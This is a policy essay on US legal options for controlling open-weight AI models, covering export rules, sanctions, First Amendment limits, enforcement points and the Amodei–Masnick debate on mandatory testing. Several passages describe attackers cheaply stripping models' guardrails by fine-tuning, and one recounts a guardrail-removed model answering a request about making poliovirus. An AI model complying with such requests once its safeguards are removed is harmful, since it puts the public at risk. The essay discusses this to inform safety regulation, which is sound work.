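Commerce first controlled model weights in January 2025, in a rule that mainly concerned exports of AI chips. The rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send such weights to China or Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

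The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. The law firm Freshfields expected this threshold to rise as open models improved.

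Such a link makes sense because guarding a closed model achieves little if a rival can download an open model that is just as good. But it also lets a developer in another country loosen American controls by publishing a strong model. The best open models are now about three months behind the best closed ones on general ability, so the rule would cover little more than the newest closed models.

Commerce also had to decide what to do about a closed model built on an open one. The rule covered such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 10^26 operations, the extra training x reaches 25% of the total when:

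x = 0.25 × (10^26 + x)

This gives about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch and far more than any ordinary fine-tuner would have used.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had warned that the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. The classification for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The rule did not restrict open weights, so it did not test whether Commerce could control them.

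Without that classification, Commerce can still notify an individual company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights stay on American servers, so only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. BIS had historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or otherwise receive its code.

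When someone abroad downloads open weights, the software clearly moves, but the exclusion for published technology usually exempts it. A drafter who wants one export rule for both open-weight models and models used remotely therefore has to settle whether remote use counts as an export and whether published weights stay exempt.

### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US financial sanctions. Congress amended it in 1988 and 1994 so that the president cannot use it to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs. The Commerce Department's 2019 supply-chain power comes from the same act, so the exemption could limit it too.

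Courts have applied the exemption to software at least indirectly. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have regulated the videos and messages that users exchanged. The judges were protecting that content and did not have to decide whether a program is itself informational material.

No court appears to have decided that question for weights. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could argue that the weights are a finished work that anyone can copy, like a book on a disc. Treasury could reply that people use K3 to do work, not to learn what is in the file. That reply seems stronger against a company that uses K3 as a coding tool than against a researcher who studies its weights.

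Even if the exemption covers weights, Treasury's regulations generally limit it to works that are complete at the time of the transaction. Downloading K3 might qualify, but paying Moonshot to fine-tune it for a customer would not. The statute also does not exempt exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Sanctions on a laboratory would therefore be easier to defend legally when they stop services and future work than when they stop people from copying a published file.

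Treasury would also have to specify whether it was sanctioning a company or a model. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning parts of Tornado Cash, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Those parts were programs that nobody could change or control, so the court did not consider them anyone's property. K3 differs from those programs because Moonshot still claims rights to it through its licence, but the ruling is a reason to name Moonshot in the order rather than K3.

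### Bernstein, Junger and source code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits any control on publishing weights, whichever statute the government uses. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. An article in Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the paper describing it. A district court ruled that both were speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking.

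A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but stressed that its ruling covered source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas, and not all software. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so the panel's opinion never became binding.

The second case came from Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government can have a legitimate national security interest in regulating what code does. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

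### Whether weights are speech

People can't read a model's weights as Bernstein's colleagues could read the source code of Snuffle, his encryption program. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on sharing dangerous weights regulates what the weights do rather than what they express, and that weights generally express nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of this kind even on source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

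Another article in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to be "pure speech". On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so. The article concedes that its view is contestable and does not argue that AI systems are beyond regulation.

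The first argument is more convincing for a threshold based on dangerous ability. A model's training text is expressive, but a file computed from that text is not necessarily expressive too. The argument is weaker when a government objects to a model's political output. A rule that barred Chinese models for repeating Communist Party narratives would single out a viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. A rule that barred any model from hospital systems if it failed a hijacking test would apply regardless of viewpoint.

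Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still treat a restriction on open release as a prior restraint by an administrative agency. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its measures on open models.

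If weights count as speech but the rule concerns only what they do, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would need an important reason unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not restrict much more speech than that reason required. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and upheld the law. The justices relied on the risk that China could collect data from 170 million American users. A government could make a similar case against DeepSeek's own app, but not against DeepSeek's weights on an isolated American server, because that copy sends nothing to China.

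Whichever test applies, evidence of marginal risk would help the government in court. A judge who asks why the rule is necessary will want to know what the model lets an attacker do that existing models do not, and why a narrower measure would not be enough.

### Licences that could survive a challenge

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, a question he treats as unsettled. This is sensible, because if a government assumes weights are not speech, a single court ruling could strike down its whole licensing system, perhaps years after developers had adapted to it.

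The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board had to decide quickly and that, to stop a film, it had to go to court itself and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. The appeal judges in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules had no firm deadlines, gave officials too much discretion and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

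A licence for weights could follow the same pattern. The agency would publish its capability threshold in advance and have, say, 30 days to test a model. To block the release after that, it would have to ask a judge. Film boards could let a film through if they missed the deadline, but nobody can recall weights once they are released, so the law could let the judge extend the delay for a short, fixed period when the agency shows early signs of a dangerous ability. The judge could see sensitive biological results in private.

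Export law is a poor basis for a licensing system because the 2018 act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the ordinary statute on challenging agencies in court. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but a system built on the act would have one of the faults the judges found in Bernstein's case. The bills in Congress that provide for testing before release could avoid this fault by including deadlines and court review.

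### What an inspector can see

A lawful control still needs someone to enforce it. For export controls, that means finding the chokepoints that Khawam stresses. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, places these upstream of the weights, in chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model-building knowledge. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that downstream, companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect abuse. Controls on chips can slow a rival country's next model, but only a company hosting a model could notice that a customer is using it to write malware.

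| Step | What an inspector can see | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer, the weights, test results | Developers abroad, models already published |
| Repository | Files, uploaders' accounts, download records | Copies passed on directly or from sites abroad |
| Host | Customers, payments, volume of use, any saved prompts | Private copies, hosts abroad |
| Chip | Sales, location, owner, large rental contracts | Which model is running, laptops, smuggled chips |
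| Business user | Products, suppliers' declarations, test records | Undeclared models, individuals |

If a criminal rented GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital, investigators might find an account, a card payment and the prompts that produced the attack code. If the criminal ran a private copy instead, investigators would have only the traces left on the hospital's machines and might never learn which model wrote the code. Tse and colleagues note that a developer cannot detect patterns of abuse in private copies or trace an attack to its source. A private copy can also produce text and images without labels marking them as AI-generated.

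Casper and colleagues point out that the lack of monitoring also affects regulators, long before any crime occurs, by making it harder to study risks, weigh costs against benefits and find good places to intervene. A repository's download figures do not help much, because one downloaded copy may be installed on a thousand machines, and one company's automated system may download the same model many times.

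Even a private copy of K3 leaves some trace, because running it takes a lot of hardware. The file is 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights in memory takes at least 20 chips, which in practice means three servers with eight chips each. An inspector could find the sale or rental of this equipment, but could not tell it apart from the many legitimate orders of that size.

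### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The November 2026 rule on remote use of advanced American chips narrows an old exception. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS (2026), which published the rule, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A customer's nationality depends on its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. A data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers comes under the rule if it later starts serving Chinese companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers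 have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^17. Kimi K2 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a Chinese laboratory could train a similar model on a cluster just under the limit in about 115 days. Training K3, at the lower estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 operations, would take a little over a year.

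The limit seems well suited to slowing the training of large new models, but a laboratory could try to split its work among several data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked" facilities, meaning those networked to work as one. Inspectors would have to examine network connections as well as contracts, and a laboratory could still train a separate, smaller model at each site.

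The rule changes little for models already published. At three servers per copy, a Chinese company could run about 30 copies of K3 without reaching the limit. An American or German customer can rent any number of chips, because the rule depends on where customers are based, not what they run. Inspectors will learn more about who rents large clusters, but not whether renters are using them to fine-tune a model for hacking. Comments on the rule are open until January 19, 2027, so the limit may still change.

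### Whether restrictions drive use out of sight

Restrictions could also make enforcement harder by pushing users to channels that regulators don't monitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) predicts that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will use models through informal channels, countries without their own computing power will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules. Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* predicts that broad export controls will make it harder for officials to see where models go.

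Gomes offers several pieces of evidence. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs such as Ollama let people run compressed versions at home. Gomes also recalls that the US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, because people could copy the code.

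None of this evidence measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. The smuggling case shows that people evade controls on chips, but also that investigators can catch them. Gartner's respondents described staff breaking an employer's rule, often one that carries no legal penalty, and the 69% includes respondents who only suspected it. Hugging Face grew without any general restriction on open models, so its growth shows how easily people could move to private copies but doesn't show that a rule would make them do so. Encryption is the closest comparison because encryption programs and weights are both files that people can copy, though running a model can take far more hardware than running an encryption program did in the 1990s.

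Whether displacement outweighs the benefit of a restriction depends on two quantities. Let d be the share of misuse that hosts currently detect and stop, and m the share of misusers who would move to private copies if hosts had to drop the model. If nobody detects misuse of private copies, and each misuser does the same harm, the restriction reduces undetected misuse only when:

m < 1 − d

If hosts stop 40% of misuse, the restriction backfires only if more than 60% of misusers move to private copies. If hosts stop 90%, it backfires if more than 10% move. Gomes's argument is therefore stronger the better hosts already monitor. It matters less for skilled attackers, who probably use private copies already.

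Gomes accepts that licences, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says the gain may disappear if users have no supervised alternative. FDD goes further and rejects the idea that export controls are futile, arguing that well-chosen controls delay China's models and raise their cost even if they do not stop them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because FDD defends controls on chips and know-how, while Gomes mainly criticises controls on files and also wants more enforcement at the chip.

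Gomes proposes building checks into the hardware. New chips would produce a signed record of large training runs and report regularly that they were complying with agreed rules. A chip without an internet connection could check its operating licence locally and slow down when the licence expired. Inspectors could then see activity that contracts cannot reveal, such as a training run split among several customers' accounts. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would stay in use for years and that governments could misuse a remote switch to suppress rivals or monitor legitimate research. He would require several parties to authorise any shutdown and keep public logs of each decision.

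The proposal is poorly suited to open-weight models. For the most capable models, Gomes would tie each running copy to an approved machine to prevent unauthorised copying. People could not then freely download and run those models, so they would no longer be open-weight in practice. Gomes himself stresses that people can run small models on consumer hardware, which data-centre chip rules would not cover. He lists records of training runs as a defence against guardrail removal, but removal takes so little computing that a rule recording only runs above a set size would probably miss it.

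An agency could test for displacement before committing to the control by asking hosts to stop serving one listed model for three months. It could compare the model's sales abroad, downloads from foreign repositories and the number of attacks that investigators trace to it before and after hosts stop serving it. The number of attacks would be the hardest to interpret, because a fall could mean that attackers had given up or had moved to private copies.

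## Comparing the four controls in practice

A legislator who chooses one of the four controls over a ban may still get the same result. How far the controls differ depends on which models developers stop releasing, who loses access, and whether the control affects an attacker who already has an offline copy.

### The argument that the controls converge

The argument has four steps, and each needs a premise that could be false.

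1. Nobody can police copies after release, so a limit on users has to act at release, where it can only stop publication. This assumes that the people the government wants to exclude can get a copy and run it without a company's help.
2. Attackers can remove guardrails, so a regulator has to test the altered model. A capability threshold and a guardrail requirement then fail the same models. This assumes that no guardrail survives the attack and that both rules draw the line at the same level of ability.
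3. A limit on contributors from one country removes the leading open models. This assumes that the leading models come from that country and that the rule covers weights already in circulation.
4. Each control therefore removes the best open models and leaves the weaker ones, as a ban on the best models would. This assumes that the leading models from that country are also the ones dangerous enough to fail a test.

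Anyone can run a laptop model privately, so a limit on its users has to be imposed at release. But few people have the hardware to run a private copy of Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A petty criminal would have to rent K3 from a host, and a government can still regulate hosts after release. The argument for stopping publication is therefore strongest for small models, even though governments usually have the least reason to act on them.

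The second step is easier to check with R = (A − F) / (U − F), the earlier measure of how much dangerous ability remains after an attack on a guardrail. U is the model's score without the guardrail, A is its score after the attack, and F is the accepted floor. Suppose a guardrail rule fails any model with R above 0.2, and a capability threshold fails any model with A above T. If the attack removes the guardrail completely, A equals U, so R is 1 for every model that scores above F. If the regulator also sets T equal to F, the two rules fail the same models.

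The capability threshold and the guardrail rule can give different results when T is higher than F. Suppose F is 40 and T is 60. A model that scores 50 after losing its guardrail passes the threshold but fails the guardrail rule. A model can also pass both even though it would be dangerous without its guardrail. For example, if filtering the training data cuts a model's score from 70 to 45, and the score stays at 45 after the attack, R is (45 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.17.

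The premise about guardrails is mostly true at present, since attackers can undo most of them cheaply. But a model can also pass because it has no dangerous abilities for guardrails to block. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American AI company Thinking Machines describes how it tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave early access to four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions were no more useful for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than existing open models, so the company published the weights.

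OpenAI had published gpt-oss after a similar test, so testing the altered model does not automatically stop open release. However, neither company's model was at the frontier, and Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models approach the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes making open models trail closed ones as a precaution. A rule that compares each release with existing open models could make them trail, because a developer could pass only by staying close to what others had already published.

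The third step has some support because most of the capable open models are Chinese, but losing all the Chinese ones would set American users back by only about three months. That is a real setback, but a much smaller one than losing open models altogether. Some limits on contributors, such as an Entity List entry, would avoid even that setback because they leave published weights available.

The fourth step holds for K3, a capable Chinese model with weak guardrails. It fails for a strong American model, which a capability threshold might stop but a limit on Chinese contributors would not. It also fails for the thousands of weak models built on Qwen, which the contributor limit might stop but the threshold would not.

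### What keeps them apart

The controls differ most clearly in how they affect small models. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. A limit on users or contributors covers all models unless the drafter adds a cut-off. A rule that every downloader must show a passport would apply to a student downloading a small translation model as well as to a criminal looking for K3.

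Exemptions can change how strict a control is in practice. Verified researchers could be allowed to study a blocked model under a capability threshold, and a limit on contributors could exempt derivatives that an American company has fine-tuned and tested. Thinking Machines suggests a middle course in which users fine-tune a model through a service while the provider keeps the weights and can monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a financial interest in the idea. The arrangement might be enough for a law firm that wants a model in its house style, but it would not suit a hospital that cannot send its data to an outside company or a researcher who needs to examine the weights directly.

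The four controls also differ in who pays for them. Developers pay for capability tests, hosts pay for identity checks, and businesses pay to replace a forbidden contributor's model. Gomes would make commercial distributors liable for foreseeable harms, which would move more of the cost to hosts. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, worry most about start-ups, universities and students, who often cannot afford the leading closed models. They report that American companies in coding and law already build on open models, including Chinese ones. However, most of their figures show the value of open-source software in general and do not measure what a limit on open weights would cost.

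Mistakes are also easier to correct under some controls than others. A regulator cannot undo a release it wrongly allowed. If it wrongly blocks a release, it can reverse the decision, though the developer may have lost most of the benefit by then. For example, a model that matched the best closed models before a six-month review would be about as good as the American open models already available when it was cleared. A limit on contributors is just as easy to repeal, but a business that has spent six months replacing a Chinese model may not switch back.

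The four controls may differ most in how developers comply with them. Moonshot can remove dangerous material from its training data, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a capability threshold or guardrail requirement could reward it for doing so. A limit on Chinese contributors would not, because it would apply to Moonshot however safe its models were. A government that wants developers of open models to invest in safety should prefer rules they can meet by making their models safer.

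### Kimi K3 and a laptop model under each control

The two tables below are an original analysis, not findings from a published study. They compare K3 with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that runs on a laptop. Both are Chinese and already public. Suppose the United States adopted one control at a time, on these terms:

- **Users.** American repositories and hosts must verify everyone's identity and refuse people on a government list.
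- **Contributors.** Nobody in the United States may host, download or use models from Moonshot or Alibaba.
- **Capability.** Nobody in the United States may offer or use a model that completes AISI's 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts, after testers have removed its guardrails.
- **Guardrails.** A repository may offer a model above that same line only if the guardrails in its weights survive tampering. A host may offer one if its whole service, including its filters, blocks the attack.

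K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it exceeds the capability limit. Its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so the downloadable version also fails the guardrail rule. A host could still pass that rule by adding a good filter. Qwen3-8B is probably far below the capability limit, since the much larger GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

The start-up rents K3 from a host and runs its own copy of Qwen3-8B. The academic downloads both models to study their weights. The criminal wants to break into companies and knows where to find models.

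**Kimi K3**

| Control | Moonshot | US host | Start-up | Academic | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on users | Loses few customers | Pays for identity checks | Keeps K3 after a check | Keeps K3 after a check | Loses US hosts if identified |
| Limit on contributors | Loses the US market | Drops K3 | Switches model | Loses K3 | Loses US hosts |
| Capability threshold | Loses the US market unless it changes the model | Drops K3 | Switches model | Loses K3 unless exempt | Loses US hosts |
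| Guardrail requirement | Keeps US hosts, loses US downloads | Pays for a filter | Keeps K3, with some mistaken refusals | Loses the weights unless exempt | Loses useful answers from US hosts |

**Qwen3-8B**

| Control | Alibaba | US host | Start-up | Academic | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on users | Loses anonymous US downloads | Pays for identity checks | Shows identification for new downloads | Shows identification for new downloads | Keeps a private copy |
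| Limit on contributors | Loses the US market | Drops the model | Replaces it in the product | Loses the model | Keeps a private copy |
| Capability threshold | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Guardrail requirement | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A limit on contributors and a capability threshold have nearly the same effect on American users of K3, but only the limit on contributors removes the laptop model. The guardrail requirement has the same effect on downloads as the capability threshold, but it lets a start-up keep renting K3 from a host with a good filter. The limit on users leaves both models on the market but makes them less convenient to use.

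Neither the four controls nor an outright ban would affect an attacker who has an offline copy of the model and the hardware to run it. Under most of the controls, a criminal without the hardware for K3 would lose access to American hosts but could look for a careless host abroad.

The tables would look different if an American company had built K3 and not yet published it. A capability threshold or guardrail requirement could then stop the release, leaving the criminal no copy to find. A limit on Chinese contributors would allow the release. A limit on users would either stop the release or rely on every approved recipient to keep the file private. Controls short of a ban can therefore keep a model from attackers, but only when the government acts before release and no foreign developer has published an equivalent.

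The criminal in the tables is resourceful, but many criminals are not. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy argues that outlawing models that fail safety tests would drive them underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary people as other illegal services. That could deter people who would misuse a model if it were easy to find but would not search hard for one. But beginners do not need to remove guardrails themselves if someone else has already published an altered model. MacCarthy gives the example of Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, who told a Chinese model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked in a laboratory, so the episode does not show how much danger it added.

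### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction delays people only until they find something equally good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a model with three groups: sophisticated attackers, defenders and opportunists. Each sophisticated attacker or defender finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. If the developer publishes immediately instead of restricting the model, the expected capability that a group gains at time t is:

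q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that a member would still have no substitute at time t.

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they take on average about 1.05 and 1.43 years to find a substitute. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking one, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to defenders. It adds most to opportunists, who may have no other way to get the capability.

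Commey's model compares controlled access, early access for defenders, open release with guardrails and open release with few restrictions, and each was the best policy under some assumptions. The rates in the model are assumed rather than measured. Commey warns that a bigger gain for defenders does not by itself justify release, because misuse by opportunists and irreversible losses may outweigh it.

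Anyone who ignores American law can already download K3 without waiting, so a new American restriction would mostly delay people who obey it. Opportunists matter much more for an unpublished model with dangerous biological abilities, and a restriction could keep nearly all of them from getting it.

### Amodei and Masnick on mandatory testing

In July 2026, several technology leaders proposed ways to manage these risks. On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a federally supervised, industry-funded body to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). NTIA's report on open weights had already advised the government to define which models need tests before their developers publish them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the industry's open letter on July 27.

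In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

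He worries secondarily about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which might pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, but argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says "has never been my goal".

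Amodei wants the United States to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants tests used to determine whether open models pose more risk, and mentions research on modular training as one way to make them safer. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

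He agrees with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

Two days later, Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He summarised Amodei's position as opposing a ban while banning "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". His strongest objection is that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also rejected the claim that distillation is theft, comparing it with how closed developers learned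 from other people's writing, and noted that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books.

Masnick accepts that safety testing is important but fears that a legal requirement would become an expensive box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford, protecting them from smaller rivals. He also argues that open software has historically led people to fix flaws faster, and that Amodei gives little evidence that AI is different. He thinks vetting technologies in advance tends to work badly and hands the market to foreign competitors. He is less critical of chip controls, which he says have problems of their own but do not target a business model.

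**Distillation.** Masnick is right that if K3 helps a criminal hack a company, it does not matter how Moonshot trained it. But his objection does not answer Amodei's main fear, that China will catch up with the United States. Copying could help China do so even if every copied model is harmless to the public. How much it helps is uncertain, and testing the finished model would not settle the question. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges. Amodei concedes that companies can often identify such accounts only after much of the copying has happened. That delay supports his request for government help, but his argument concerns rivalry between states and should not count as evidence for a safety control on open weights.

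**The cost of testing.** The evidence on whether small developers can afford testing is mixed. Few could match OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, but Thinking Machines, a much younger company, managed outside testing and hostile fine-tuning. Amodei's exemption, which Masnick does not discuss, would protect most start-ups, but not one that built a highly capable model. Vague rules could be a barrier even if the tests were cheap. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval.

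Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories such as Anthropic gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, which critics call regulatory capture. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have independent testers and public pass marks, but it does not show that testing open models is unnecessary.

**Attackers and defenders.** Masnick's comparison with open-source software fits hacking better than biology, because people can patch software but not a disease. Amodei has the better argument on biology, although tests so far have not proved that open models can make a pandemic weapon. On hacking, the evidence does not yet show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

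**Whether testing becomes a ban** depends on what happens when a model fails, which the main text of Amodei's post does not specify. MacCarthy would ban a model that fails. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may proceed if it misses a deadline. This would not amount to a ban, but it would do little to stop a dangerous release, and the review would matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

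If failing a test does block release, the same rule will affect open models more than closed ones, because only closed developers can count filters and account monitoring towards a pass. So Masnick is right that an evenly worded rule would not be neutral in effect. But the unequal effect reflects a real difference in what attackers can do, and it applies only to models with dangerous abilities. Most useful open models would remain legal under Amodei's proposal if the regulator set the threshold high enough.

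Amodei's hope that testing will be global has the least support. Without global testing, American developers might have to withhold models while Chinese rivals publish similar ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. Mandatory testing could therefore have some of the effects Masnick fears, even if it were cheap and fair. A common rule with China on biological weapons would make the proposal much stronger, because that is where both governments have the clearest reason to prevent a release.

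### Scheduled release after a risk evaluation

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes giving American laboratories a reason to publish more models. In its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business that builds on one cannot plan for the next. Laboratories don't publish even their older closed models, partly because they fear distillation.

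Those laboratories also want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let rivals cooperate on security threats without risking an antitrust case. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it if the laboratories committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each passes an independent risk evaluation. Hosts would compete to sell access to the models, which should push prices towards the cost of computing. The researchers think such competition is also why Chinese models win largely on price.

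On the three measures, the proposal differs from all four controls because it adds models and takes access away from nobody. An attacker could download the new models too, so the proposal's safety depends on the evaluation. Evaluators would still have to remove the guardrails and decide how much capability is too much. The proposal therefore contains a capability threshold, with a legal benefit for laboratories that take part. It could make such a threshold easier to accept by giving American users an alternative to the Chinese models.

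A schedule that depends on passing a test cannot be fully predictable. If a model fails, the laboratory could publish a weaker version by the same date, or the contract could allow a fixed extension. The contract would also have to define "capable", or a laboratory could meet its commitment with models that nobody wants.

A model's age at release also matters. A laboratory that published a leading closed model after six months would roughly match Amazon's Ergo, which is already available. To match the best Chinese open model, it would have to publish after about three months. In October, open models were still six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a three-month-old model could have given attackers new abilities. That gap may since have narrowed, but evaluators still have more to catch the sooner a laboratory publishes.

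A longer schedule gives defenders time to use the closed version first. Commey's model includes a similar window, in which a defender must finish deploying protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose that attackers have Commey's rate of 0.95, and that deployment takes a software company two weeks on average and a hospital three months on average. The software company's chance of finishing in time is 62% with a two-week window and 96% with a six-month window. The hospital's chance is 14% with the shorter window and 74% with the longer one. The deployment times are invented, but the example shows why a schedule that suits browser makers could leave hospitals exposed.

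The antitrust side of the bargain is also disputed. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A narrow safe harbour would list what laboratories may share, such as reports of attacks and fake accounts, and exclude agreements on prices or release dates. Laboratories might find this too small a reward for publishing their models. A broad safe harbour would weaken competition among closed laboratories to increase it among hosts of open models.

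*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law requiring large laboratories to publish small versions of their most advanced models so that outsiders can study them. Academics might learn a lot about how a closed model behaves from its smaller version, if the two behave alike. A start-up that needs a model as capable as K3 would still have to find one another way.
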